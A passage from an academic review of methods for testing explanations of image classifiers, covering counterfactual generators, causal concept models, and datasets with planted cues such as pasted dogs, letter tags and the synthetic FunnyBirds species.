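The method depends on the generator, which may learn the same associations as the classifier and draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a random label unrelated to the image should have almost none. In their test on coloured digits, the random label had an effect of 0.003. Passing both checks does not prove that the estimate is right. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible for a bird whose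 throat must be either black or white.

Bjøru and colleagues deal with related concepts by adding a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. If this model includes a link from age to grey hair, making a person older can also turn the hair grey before a generator produces the new image. Their measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that adding a concept would make the classifier predict a class, given an image where the concept is absent and the classifier does not predict that class. They demonstrate the method on classifiers trained on CelebA. The results depend on the causal model, so two people who disagree about what causes grey hair could get different explanations of the same classifier.

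### Planting the cue in advance

Researchers can also build a dataset to control what a network can rely on. Yang and Kim pasted objects from one collection of images into scenes from another, such as a dog into a bamboo forest, and trained ten scene classifiers on the resulting images. In the first classifier's training images, every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did. Each later classifier was trained with dogs in one more scene, until the last was trained with dogs in all ten.

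The first classifier recognized 97% of the bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without one, while the last recognized 95% and 93%. A dog that appears in every scene does not help to tell the scenes apart, so the network gains little from using it. The dog's exact importance to either classifier is unknown, but a sound explanation must assign it more importance for the first.

A network may not use a cue planted in its training data. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) added letter tags to photographs of zebras ("Z"), taxis ("T") and cucumbers ("C"). By testing on photographs with the wrong tags, they found that a network trained only on tagged photographs called any image without a "T" or a "C" a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". An attribute table would correctly list the "Z" tag for every zebra in that dataset, but an explanation would also be correct to give the tag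 no importance.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, applied the idea to whole objects. They designed 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images. They can generate the same bird without its beak, so they don't need to cover the beak with a black patch. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so such birds are not new to the network at test time. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them.

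The importance of a part is how much the class score drops when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues call these values an estimated ground truth, because removing one part at a time assumes that the network processes each part separately. If a network can recognize the class from either the beak or the tail, removing only one of them would barely change the score, and both would appear unimportant.

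The bird dataset was used to evaluate explanations of single images, but it would also suit class weights. Because the species were designed, their attribute table has no labelling errors, and removing parts from the birds shows what the network relies on. The weights of a concept bottleneck trained on these birds could therefore be compared with both the table and the effect of removing parts. If every species with a curved beak had a large weight for it, but removing the beak did not change the model's output, the weights would match the table but misrepresent the model's behaviour.
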